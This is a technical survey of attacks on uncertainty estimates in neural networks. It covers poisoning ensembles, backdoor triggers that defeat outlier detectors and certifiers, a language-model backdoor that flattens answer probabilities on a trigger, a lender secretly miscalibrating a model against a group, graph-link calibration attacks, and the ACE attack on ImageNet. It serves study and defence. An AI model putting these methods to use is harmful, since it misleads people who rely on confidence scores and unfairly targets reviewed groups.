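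The 2023 experiments covered several image datasets and a detector of COVID-19 misinformation. According to the paper's abstract, state-of-the-art uncertainty methods "could be extremely vulnerable". The abstract supports the claim that such attacks exist, but it doesn't name the methods attacked or give success rates or a poison budget, so it can't support an estimate of how many images an attacker needs. It mentions no sampling, and gradient-based attacks of this kind can work without it, so there is no reason to count this as Monte Carlo poisoning. The paper cites the 2021 version of MC-AA, which may be one way the two subjects became linked.

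DUQ illustrates how correctly labelled images could have this effect. Suppose a network classifies animals and an attacker wants it to accept a photograph of a truck. The attacker slightly changes some cat images so that their features resemble the truck's. Training pulls the features of cat images towards the centre for cats, and the truck's features may move with them. If the truck's features move from 3σ to σ away from that centre, its score under the DUQ formula rises from 0.01 to 0.61. The attack has to keep working as training changes the network's features.

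An ensemble should be harder to fool than a single network. Suppose five networks each give a probability of 0.95 to one of two classes for the truck, two of them favouring the first class and three the second. The mutual information is 0.48 nats. If the poison makes all five favour the first class with the same probability, the mutual information falls to zero. But if one network still favours the second class, it is 0.34 nats, and the truck may well be rejected. The attacker therefore needs poison that works for nearly every set of starting weights.

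### Easy and hard targets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much the success of an attack varies between targets. They used gradient matching on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images. The attacker could make small changes to 500 training images (1 per cent), but could not change any labels. The targets were 100 test images of planes, each paired with all nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attacks. They tried each attack on eight networks with different starting weights.

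The average success rate was 79 per cent, but few attacks had a rate close to that. In 59 per cent of cases the attack succeeded on all eight networks, and in 17 per cent it succeeded on three or fewer.

The difference matters a great deal for ensembles. If every attack had an independent 79 per cent chance of fooling each network, it would fool all five members of an ensemble only 31 per cent of the time. But any five of the eight networks would have agreed on the attacker's class in at least 59 per cent of cases, provided that the same poisoned images were used for all eight. The average therefore makes ensembles look safer than they are for easy targets, and it hides the hard targets on which the attack usually fails.

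To predict which targets are easy to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks for 40 passes through the data and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. They call this the ergodic prediction accuracy. For planes, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 50 images with the highest accuracy and 94 per cent on the 50 with the lowest.

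A clean network's final confidence in an image was a poor guide to how easily that image could be poisoned. In a test of an attack meant to make the network classify planes as birds, the researchers compared the steadiest images with less steady ones that ended training with a confidence above 0.98. Average confidence was 0.9985 in the steady group and 0.9999 in the other, yet the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the steady group and 91 per cent of the time on the other.

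The gap between easy and hard targets grows when the attacker can alter fewer images. These are the success rates for photographs of dogs:

| Targets | 500 images altered | 250 | 125 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiest predictions during clean training | 96% | 74% | 59% | 26% |
| Least steady predictions | 99% | 96% | 95% | 66% |

Altering more images doesn't necessarily help much with hard targets. In a separate test on ten of them, the success rate rose only from 64 per cent with 500 altered images to 73 per cent with 2,500.

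These comparisons use the extremes, which makes the measure look more useful than it is for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the measure's correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, although it reached −0.51 for another attack, bullseye polytope. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66 per cent of the steadiest images and 25 per cent of the least steady. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class had only 500 training images.

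All the targets belonged to classes that the networks had learned. A variant of the measure, which counts how often the most common prediction occurs, can also be applied to out-of-distribution inputs, which have no correct class. Networks with different starting weights tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so these inputs would count as unsteady by this measure. The inputs a network should reject may therefore be among the easiest to poison. Xu and colleagues mention that unusual inputs might be easy targets but did not test this.

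Getting the network to predict a new class is not enough if the system rejects predictions with low confidence. In another experiment, researchers kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The bullseye polytope attack made the network assign 95 per cent of the easy targets to the attacker's class, and average confidence in that class rose by 0.66. Average confidence in the true class fell by 0.75, so the attacker's class can't have started above 0.25 on average and must have ended between 0.66 and 0.91. A system that required a confidence of 0.95 would still have rejected some of these images. Feature collision did much worse, with a success rate of 28 per cent and a rise in confidence of 0.16.

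Xu and colleagues also propose a measure that could apply more directly to uncertainty. They find the smallest single gradient step in a clean network's weights that makes it assign the target to a given wrong class. Doing this for all nine wrong classes takes about a second. The same search could instead look for the smallest step that raises the network's confidence on an outlier above the rejection threshold, which would estimate how easily poisoning could make the network accept it. This version would need its own validation, because even for ordinary misclassification the original measure sometimes ranked the wrong classes incorrectly.

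All these figures are for an attacker who knows the training data, the network's design and the training procedure. Attackers who have to guess these and craft the poison on a substitute network do much worse.

### Triggers that change confidence

In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger, such as a white square in one corner, on some of the training images. The trained network behaves normally until it receives an input with the trigger. Most backdoors are meant to cause a chosen misclassification, but they can also make a network accept inputs it should reject. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) reports that, for various existing backdoors, putting the trigger on images very unlike the training data made the network treat them as if they resembled that data. The network has learned to rely so heavily on the trigger that the rest of the image has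 little effect on its output.

*Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) describes a backdoor designed for this purpose, which evaded current outlier detectors and resisted various backdoor defences. A backdoor requires more access than the attack by Zeng and colleagues, because the attacker must also alter the input at prediction time. But one trigger can work on many inputs, and the attacker does not have to choose them in advance.

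A trigger can also make a network uncertain. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) attacked systems that include a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could alter the predicted class. If it can't find a proof, the system abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a person. The researchers added 1 per cent more images to the MNIST training data, each with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels and a random label. Because neither the square nor the digit helps predict a random label, the best a network can do on such images is to give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1.

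With ordinary training, accuracy on clean digits stayed at 98 per cent. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, the certifier certified 88 per cent of the digits with the white square before the attack, but only 16 per cent afterwards. Accuracy on those digits also fell, from 98 to 29 per cent, so the attack affected more than the uncertainty. Lorenz and colleagues argue that this drop in accuracy hardly matters to the attacker, since a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test for it. They also show that an attacker who controls the training procedure can add a loss term that restores accuracy on triggered inputs.

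In one setting, the random labels were meant to make the system abstain but mostly led it to certify wrong answers. This can happen because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. When the victim trained the network specifically to earn certificates for changes of up to 0.05, the system still certified 94 per cent of the triggered digits. Accuracy on triggered digits, averaged over networks trained for five sizes of change, was only 9 per cent. A network that gave every triggered digit the same class would produce figures like these, because its predictions would be very stable but right only about a tenth of the time.

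A backdoor can change a language model's uncertainty without changing its answer. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), the attacker fine-tunes a model on multiple-choice questions with two losses. One pushes the answer probabilities towards equality when the question contains a trigger, and the other preserves the model's original answer. With four options, each would get a probability of about 0.25, with the original answer slightly ahead. This attacker needs access to the model and its fine-tuning, which someone who can only insert records into a dataset would not have.

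Attackers may also be able to use a company's procedure for removing data. Privacy laws give people a right to have their records erased, and some "unlearning" methods remove a record's influence from a trained network. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies malicious unlearning requests that shift a network's uncertainty while preserving its predicted labels. Like the deletion attacks on Bayesian regression, this attack removes information, but the data's owner carries out the removal. Poisoning can also distort conformal prediction, which reports a set of possible classes instead of one confidence (*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*; Scholten and Günnemann, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, 2024).

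### Owners who train in doubt

Sometimes the network's owner wants its uncertainty estimates to be wrong. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly refusing them. The lender trains its network to give members of that group low-confidence predictions, then uses the uncertainty to justify sending them through a long review. The researchers built an attack called Mirage to show that this is feasible.

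The owner first trains and calibrates an ordinary network, then continues training with two losses. Inputs outside the chosen group keep the usual classification loss. For inputs in the group, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and a nearly flat target. With C classes, the target gives each wrong class a probability of (1 − ε)/C and the correct class ε more, so the correct class still has the highest probability. With 20 classes and ε = 0.15, the correct class gets 0.19 and each of the others 0.04.

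The table shows four of the tests. The intended confidence follows from the formula, and the other figures come from the experiments.

| Task | Group singled out | Share of data | Intended confidence | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Calibration error overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.19 | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 |
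| Age from a photograph, 12 classes | White men | 22.9% | 0.22 | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Loan repayment, 2 classes | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.2% | 0.60 | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Income above $50,000, 2 classes | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 0.55 | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 |

In every group, the calibration error at least doubled while accuracy hardly changed. An auditor who checked only accuracy would therefore find nothing wrong.

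On CIFAR-100, however, the willows can't account for most of that increase. They make up 1 per cent of the images, so changing their confidence can change the expected calibration error by at most 0.02, even if they all move to a different bin. The reported increase is 0.116. The extra training must therefore have changed the confidence of other images too, and a more careful owner might raise the overall error much less.

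The method is also more limited with two classes, because the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5. In the loan example, the intended confidence is 0.60, so the lender would have to review everyone at or below that level, including borderline applicants outside the group. With 20 classes, the lender could set the threshold much lower and affect fewer other people.

Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner could do this without further training. They add neurons that detect whether chosen features lie within a given range and, if so, add fixed amounts to the class scores. Outside that range, the network's output is unchanged. This would avoid the disturbance seen on CIFAR-100, but finer control over the confidences requires more neurons. Everyone in the range also gets the same additions, which suits a group whose members mostly belong to one class.

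Mirage changes the training loss and leaves the data alone, so it isn't data poisoning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that wrong labels or noisy features could have a similar effect but would be harder to tune and might reduce accuracy. To reach the same target for the willows through labels alone, the attacker would label 19 per cent of them as trees and spread the rest evenly over the other 19 classes. The usual classification loss would then favour the same nearly flat probabilities as Mirage. But about 400 of the 500 willows in the training set would have the wrong label, which a person looking through the images could easily notice. A large network might also memorise each wrong label instead of learning these nearly flat probabilities.

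## What happens to uncertainty when the graph itself is tampered with?

Changing a few links in a graph can make a classifier much more or less confident about a node while its predicted class stays the same. In a test on 100 nodes, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, lowered a graph network's confidence by an average of 0.36 without changing the predicted classes. They altered the links after training, so this was evasion. Other researchers have poisoned graphs before training, but they studied errors in the predicted classes. No known study has poisoned a graph to change only the classifier's uncertainty. The tests of MC-AA on Cora don't fill this gap because nobody had tampered with that graph.

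### Why one edit can be both poisoning and evasion

In the usual Cora set-up, the test publications are already in the graph during training, without their labels, so one edit can be both poisoning and evasion. If an attacker adds a false citation between a labelled publication and an unlabelled one before training, it can change the weights the network learns from the labelled publication, and it remains in the graph when the network classifies the unlabelled one.

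The two effects don't always occur together. If a false citation is too far from every labelled publication to affect the network's output for any of them, the training loss stays the same and the citation affects only the input. A researcher could separate the effects by training on the clean graph and testing on the altered one, then doing the reverse.

One edit also affects several nodes. If an attacker links two nodes that each have three neighbours and share none, a two-layer network's predictions can change for both nodes and all six neighbours.

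A two-class example shows how adding neighbours to a node can change uncertainty. The node and its three original neighbours each have a score of 0.9 for the first class, and the classifier averages the four scores to get 0.9, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. Adding one neighbour with a score of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.74 and raises the entropy to 0.57. Adding a second lowers the average to 0.63 and raises the entropy to 0.66, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. The predicted class would change only with the fifth such neighbour.

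The false neighbour also becomes less certain. If it and its own three neighbours started at 0.1, its average rises to 0.26 and its entropy is also 0.57. Well-connected nodes are harder to affect. If a node has 19 neighbours at 0.9 instead of three, the first false link raises its entropy only to 0.40. An attacker can also lower uncertainty by deleting links. If one of the three original neighbours had a score of 0.1, the node's entropy would be 0.61, and deleting the link to that neighbour would lower it to 0.33.

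Mutual information may not reflect any of this, because it stays at zero if every Monte Carlo dropout pass gives the node the same average of 0.74.

### Attacking confidence through the links

Dang and colleagues adapted the calibration attacks that Obadinma and colleagues developed for images, and they know of no earlier attack on the calibration of graph networks. Their attacker knows the trained network and its gradients but can only add or delete links attached to the target node. A fraudster, for example, can choose whom to send money to but can't alter other people's transactions. Links to trusted accounts could make a network classify the fraudster as legitimate with high confidence. Links to a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts could lower the network's confidence in a correct fraud label from 99 to 60 per cent, which may be too low to trigger an automatic response.

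The image attacks lower confidence by shrinking the gap between the two most probable classes. With seven classes, the gap can close when two have a probability of 0.5 each, which gives an entropy of only 0.69 nats. If all seven were equally probable, the confidence would be 0.14 and the entropy 1.95 nats. Dang and colleagues therefore minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities and a uniform distribution.

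A link is either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it by a tiny amount, and a single change may alter the predicted class. To avoid this, the Unified Graph Calibration Attack (UGCA) ranks possible changes by the product of two estimates, which are how much the change would help the attack and how large the predicted class's lead would be afterwards. If the class leads by 0.3 and a change would reduce that lead by 0.4, the second estimate is −0.1 and the change moves down the ranking. If the predicted class changes anyway, the attack switches to a loss that restores the original class. UGCA also keeps several promising altered graphs at each step rather than only the best one.

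The table gives the results for 100 target nodes.

| Attack | Successful attacks | Reduction in confidence | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to the node's links | 100 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| Fast gradient attack, a simpler method | 76 | 0.29 | 4.9 |
| UGCA | 100 | 0.36 | 9.5 |

Random changes did about two thirds as much damage as UGCA. Much of the vulnerability therefore seems to come from how graph networks combine neighbours, as in the averaging example, and an attacker can exploit it without gradients.

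The effect on calibration depended on how the owner had calibrated the network. CaGCN adjusts each node's confidence using its neighbours' confidence, and DCGC gives more weight to informative links. The figures are expected calibration errors for Cora and PubMed, a larger citation graph with three classes.

| Graph and calibration method | Before the attack | After lowering confidence | After raising confidence |
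|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| Cora, CaGCN | 0.019 | 0.108 | 0.053 |
| Cora, DCGC | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| PubMed, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.062 |
| PubMed, CaGCN | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.088 |
| PubMed, DCGC | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

Attacks that lowered confidence at least roughly doubled the calibration error with temperature scaling. Attacks that raised confidence had less effect, and they reduced the error in six of the 20 combinations of four graphs and five calibration methods. This can happen when a network is underconfident before the attack. DCGC was the most robust method, and Dang and colleagues recommend methods of this kind. But its error on Cora was lower after both attacks than before, so a stable or falling calibration error doesn't prove that the confidences for individual nodes stayed the same.

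Dang and colleagues also work out what an attacker could do with complete control over the confidences. With K classes and accuracy q, lowering every confidence to 1/K gives a calibration error of q − 1/K, which grows with accuracy. They wrongly claim that the error from raising confidence also grows with accuracy. For a network that is always right and always has a confidence of 1, their formula gives an error of 1 − 1/K, although such a network is perfectly calibrated. In the proof, they mistakenly count correct predictions of other classes instead of nodes that truly belong to the class in question. By the usual definition, raising every confidence to 1 gives an error of 1 − q, which falls as accuracy improves. This would help explain why the errors in the last column are fairly small.

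These experiments measured softmax confidence and calibration, with the predicted classes held fixed. They don't show what happens to the mutual information from Monte Carlo dropout or to the detection of unusual nodes. The networks trained on 60 per cent of the nodes, whereas the usual Cora set-up has labels for only 140 of 2,708, so the size of the effect could differ there.

### When uncertainty travels along the links

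Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, built a model (GPN) that estimates a node's epistemic uncertainty both with and without its neighbours. GPN first uses the node's features alone to estimate how densely each class fills the region around those features. It turns these densities into evidence, a count for each class that works like a number of similar examples already seen. It then replaces each node's counts with a weighted average over the graph, in which nearby nodes usually have the most weight. Each class's share of the total count is its predicted probability, and a low total means high epistemic uncertainty. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, so GPN needs no sampling.

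In the averaging example, suppose the node and its three neighbours each have counts of 18 and 2 for the two classes, and the false neighbour has 2 and 18. If we weight all five nodes equally and ignore a small constant that GPN adds to every count, the new averages are 14.8 and 5.2. The probability of the first class falls from 0.9 to 0.74 as before, but the total is still 20, so the epistemic uncertainty hasn't changed.

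Stadler and colleagues observed the same pattern on eight graphs. They altered up to 99 per cent of the links, at random or with DICE, an attack that deletes links within classes and adds links between them. Aleatoric uncertainty rose in all the models, while GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. They consider this reasonable because the average evidence around a node is unchanged. But someone who monitored only the average epistemic uncertainty would get no warning that nearly every link was false. For altered links, they report accuracy and both kinds of uncertainty but not calibration, and they don't say whether they altered the links before or after training.

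An attacker who chose the false neighbours by their evidence could do more. If the new neighbour had counts of 180 and 20, the node's total would rise from 20 to 56 while the probability of the first class stayed at 0.9, so the node would look much more familiar than it is. Stadler and colleagues prove that a node's evidence rises whenever a neighbour's does, and they consider this desirable because connected nodes are usually similar. The same property would help an attacker pass off an unusual node as ordinary, though they didn't test such an attack.

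Their tests with altered features show that averaging over a node's neighbours can correct its predicted class while hiding the alteration. They replaced the features of chosen nodes in CoraML, a citation graph similar to Cora, with random numbers. GPN still classified 82 per cent of these nodes correctly, compared with 18 per cent for a GCN with Monte Carlo dropout. GPN's evidence from features alone separated altered from unaltered nodes with an AUC of 1.00, but after averaging over the neighbours the AUC fell to 0.57. Averaging did help to detect nodes from classes missing from the training labels, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.81 for features alone.

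Calibration can also change separately from accuracy and detection. When Stadler and colleagues made GPN average the logarithms of the counts rather than the counts, accuracy on CoraML rose slightly, from 81.6 to 82.9 per cent, and the calibration error fell from 0.128 to 0.088. But the AUC for detecting nodes from missing classes fell from 0.87 to 0.71. A test of only accuracy and calibration would have favoured this version, despite its much worse detection.

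Sampling methods show a similar trade-off. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares a GCN using Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of GCNs on nodes with random binary features. Monte Carlo dropout was more accurate (82 per cent against 78), but the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty detected the altered nodes better, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.71 against 0.50.

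If scores have no upper limit, a single false neighbour can also distort their average. If four nodes have scores of 1 and a false neighbour has a score of 101, the average is 21. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, found that extreme scores badly weakened a leading detector of unusual nodes. By keeping the scores within bounds, they cut its false positive rate by 28.4 per cent on nodes made unusual by changes to the graph's structure, measured at a true positive rate of 95 per cent. Those changes were made to create unusual nodes for the test, not to make them look normal, so the result doesn't show how the detector would cope with an attacker.

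### Using uncertainty to resist poisoned links

Some earlier work used uncertainty to protect accuracy from poisoning. *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2020) introduces UM-GNN, a method that trains two networks together. One is an ordinary GCN that uses the possibly poisoned graph, and the other is a surrogate that receives only the nodes' features. Only the surrogate makes predictions after training, so later changes to the links can't affect them.

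The surrogate learns from the GCN's predictions. To judge how far to trust each one, UM-GNN runs the GCN several times with Monte Carlo dropout, averages the raw class scores, applies the softmax function and takes the entropy u of the result. Shanthamallu and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, but it is also high when every pass agrees that a node is ambiguous. Training then minimises

L = L_ce + 0.3 L_m + 0.001 L_s

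The first term is the GCN's classification loss on the labelled nodes. The second is a weighted sum over all nodes of the divergence between the two networks' predictions. The third pulls the surrogate slightly towards equal class probabilities, in case poisoning has distorted the GCN's confidence.

The weights in the second term should make uncertain nodes count for less, but the published formula makes each weight proportional to 1 + u, so uncertain nodes count for more. The intended weight was probably 1/(1 + u), which is worth checking before reimplementing the method. Even with that weight, a node with the maximum entropy for Cora's seven classes would count about a third as much as a completely certain one.

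Shanthamallu and colleagues compared UM-GNN with an ordinary GCN and two other graph networks, GAT and RGCN. RGCN was designed to resist attacks. They used the citation graphs Cora, PubMed and Citeseer, but ran the gradient-based attacks only on Cora and Citeseer. The table includes two of these attacks, Mettack and PGD. Mettack treats the links as settings to tune so that a network trained on the altered graph makes as many errors as possible. PGD searches for a small set of link changes that does the most harm.

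| Poisoning attack | Changes relative to the original number of links | UM-GNN's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random false links | 10–100% | 5–10% or more |
| DICE | 10–100% | Up to about 15% |
| Mettack | 1–10% | 3–5% |
| PGD | 1–10% | 1–2% |

UM-GNN differed most from the other models under the fast gradient attack on individual nodes. The attack targeted 100 nodes that an ordinary GCN had classified correctly, and the attacker could make as many changes to each node as the node had links. On Cora, the GCN misclassified 78 of them after the attack, GAT 71, RGCN 73 and UM-GNN 21. On Citeseer, UM-GNN misclassified 23 and the others between 73 and 76.

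None of these attacks was designed to defeat UM-GNN. The weighting can only help if poisoning makes the GCN uncertain where it is wrong. If an attacker made the GCN confidently wrong, the surrogate would learn the error at full weight. Shanthamallu and colleagues measured accuracy and, for the individual targets, the probability of the true class, but they didn't measure calibration. UM-GNN gave the true class a higher probability than the other networks did.

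In *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) keep the links at prediction time but weaken those attached to uncertain nodes. They use two kinds of uncertainty: the variance across Monte Carlo dropout passes, and an estimate of how many different classes occur within two links of a node. Their network was more accurate than RGCN under random changes, DICE and Mettack. Again, they measured accuracy but not calibration.

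The second kind of uncertainty is useful because attacks usually link nodes of different classes. An attacker trying to cause overconfidence would link nodes of the same class, which this measure wouldn't flag. An attacker could also exploit the defence by raising the uncertainty of a genuine node, since the network would then give that node less influence on its neighbours. Feng and colleagues train the estimate with class counts from the clean graph, which the victim of a poisoning attack may no longer have.

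Earlier tests of Bayesian graph networks also focused on the predicted classes. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) reports test accuracy after adding or removing links. *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification* (2018) also reports the classifier margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. A lower margin can mean either more errors or less confidence in correct predictions, so the margin doesn't isolate the effect on uncertainty.

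### Poisoning a graph for its uncertainty alone

Recent work on graph poisoning still concentrates on wrong predictions. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) lists two aims for attacks on a graph's structure: a wrong prediction for a particular node, or worse performance across the whole test set. An attack that changed the model's confidences without changing any predicted class would fit neither aim.

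Most of the methods needed to build such an attack already exist. Mettack chooses which links to change by their effect on a network trained afterwards. An attacker could replace its objective with the divergence that Dang and colleagues use and add a penalty for changing any predicted class. Keeping the predicted classes fixed might be hard, because retraining can change predictions anywhere in the graph.

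The owner's calibration step could also undo part of the damage. If the poisoned links halved every node's class scores, temperature scaling on held-out nodes from the same graph would double them back. To prevent this, the attacker would need to change the target nodes' confidence while leaving the held-out nodes much as they were, and links between the two groups make that difficult. *EvA* (2025) describes a similar complication in attacks on conformal prediction, which arises because calibration and test nodes in a graph exchange information. Dang and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking after calibration, so their results can't show how much of a poisoning attack's effect would survive calibration.

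## Do sampling-based estimates hold up when the input is attacked at prediction time?

Sampling-based estimates mostly fail when an attacker alters the input to target the estimate. In tests on ImageNet, Monte Carlo dropout did nearly as badly as a single network's plain confidence. An ensemble of ten networks did better against the smallest changes, but it also failed when the changes were little more than one brightness level in 255.

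Attacks aimed only at the predicted class can make sampling-based estimates look more robust than they are. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tests FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps instead of one. Both attacks made the network misclassify an image, but the network's dropout uncertainty rose well above the 0.222 for the clean image, so a user could have caught the error. The altered image probably lay near a decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. An attacker who also targets the uncertainty estimate can avoid that region.

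### Putting the wrong predictions first

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which leaves every predicted class unchanged. If κ(x) is the network's confidence in its predicted class for x, the attacker replaces x with

x − ε · sign(∇ₓ κ(x)) if the prediction is correct

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ κ(x)) if the prediction is wrong

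The attack moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary, which lowers the network's confidence, and misclassified images away from it, which raises confidence. If a step would change the predicted class, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt fails. Accuracy therefore stays the same. The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, but could make a good guess using another accurate network.

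MC-AA uses the same kind of step to measure uncertainty. There is no known test of MC-AA against ACE, but MC-AA would probably give misleading results, because it flags inputs near a decision boundary as uncertain, and ACE moves correctly classified inputs into that region and misclassified ones out of it.

The damage shows up in selective prediction, where a system accepts the most confident predictions and passes the rest to a person. Take four images, of which the network classifies three correctly:

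| Image | Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | Correct | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| C | Correct | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| D | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is 75 per cent before and after the attack. If the system accepts the three most confident predictions, its error rate rises from zero to one in three. If it accepts only the most confident one, its error rate rises from zero to 100 per cent.

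Averaging the error rate over all possible cut-offs gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). Here the attack raises it from 6 to 52 per cent. A partly successful attack that only moved D above C would raise it to 15 per cent.

### The ImageNet results of 2021

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on then-standard networks, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They changed pixel values by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. This raised the AURC of EfficientNetB0 from 6.9 to 55.3 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at 77.67 per cent. After the attack, almost all of the 20 per cent of predictions in which the network was most confident were wrong.

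That is close to the worst possible result. If a network has an error rate of e and every wrong prediction comes first, the AURC is e(1 + ln(1/e)), or 55.8 per cent for this network. A random order would give 22.3 per cent. The worst case is lower for a more accurate network, at 33 per cent for one with 90 per cent accuracy, so the 2021 figures don't carry over directly to current classifiers.

The table compares plain confidence with the two sampling-based estimates, for an attacker who knows the network. The figures are AURCs in per cent.

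| Network and estimate | No attack | Changes up to 0.0005 | Changes up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, plain confidence | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 |
| Ensemble of 3 ResNet50s | 6.5 | 17.7 | 53.3 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4 | 15.5 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 |
| MobileNetV2, plain confidence | 9.0 | 37.7 | 62.5 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 10 passes | 9.5 | 34.3 | 62.6 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 9.5 | 34.3 | 62.3 |

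Under the smaller attack, the ensembles still ordered their predictions better than chance, while the single ResNet50 did worse than chance. The larger attack removed nearly all the difference. Dropout gave MobileNetV2 little protection against either attack, and tripling the number of passes didn't help.

A simple linear calculation can explain why ensembles did better than dropout. Suppose the confidence gradients of T networks have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of ρ, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The gradient of the averaged confidence is then shorter than each network's own gradient by a factor of

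√((1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T)

and a small perturbation can change the average only by that fraction of what it could do to one network. With ρ = 0, ten networks reduce the effect to 32 per cent. With ρ = 0.75, they reduce it only to 88 per cent, and no number of further draws gets it below 87. Dropout passes share one set of trained weights, so their gradients should be much more alike than those of separately trained networks.

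The results for the smaller attack roughly fit this. For ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks, the AURC rose 56, 46 and 36 per cent as much as it did for the single ResNet50, while the formula with ρ = 0 gives 58, 45 and 32 per cent. For dropout with either number of passes, the rise was 86 per cent as large as for plain confidence. The AURC needn't grow in proportion to the change in confidence, so some of this agreement may be luck.

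The attacker did not need to sample to defeat dropout. The dropout figures in the table come from an attack on the confidence of a single pass with dropout switched off. With changes of up to 0.005, this attack did more damage to MobileNetV2 than a direct attack on the entropy over 30 passes, which gave an AURC of 58.8 per cent. The variance over 10 passes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, was no safer: the single-pass attack raised its AURC from 12.0 to 62.4 per cent. The results for another network, VGG16, were less regular. The larger attack gave an AURC of 40.8 per cent with 10 passes and 50.3 per cent with 30, compared with 57.2 per cent for plain confidence.

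An attacker who can't see inside the network does less damage. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the perturbations on substitute networks and queried the target only for its predicted classes. For an ensemble of five ResNet50s, changes of up to 0.005 raised the AURC to 27.9 per cent when the substitutes were other ResNet50s and to 18.2 per cent when they had different designs.

The smallest perturbations may also be hard to apply in practice. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so an attacker who can only submit such a file can't make that change exactly.

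### Four ways to spoil calibration

ACE changes the order of the confidences, while Obadinma and colleagues attacked the confidence values, also without changing the predicted classes. The search in their main tests uses the network's class probabilities but not its gradients. The table gives the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

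| Attack | What the attacker does | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | Shrinks the gap between the two most probable classes | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | Raises the top probability towards 1 | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones | 0.606 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | Moves each confidence towards a random value | 0.558 | 0.549 |

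Each attack on ResNet-50 took fewer than 80 queries per image on average. The overconfidence attack improved the transformer's calibration, because it was right 93.5 per cent of the time but had an average confidence of only 0.88. Random confidences cause less error than the maximum attack but may be harder to notice, since they look less extreme and don't all move in one direction.

The maximum attack fell well short of the theoretical limit, which is 0.99 for 100 classes at this accuracy. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of search steps. The attack's objective is probably another reason, because closing the gap between the top two classes can leave both with a probability near 0.5.

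Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images on which ResNet-50 had a confidence of about 0.9, the search needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by about 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it to 0.99. For the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884. The softmax function partly explains the difference. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 requires shrinking the gap between the raw scores by 0.81, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 requires widening it by 2.40.

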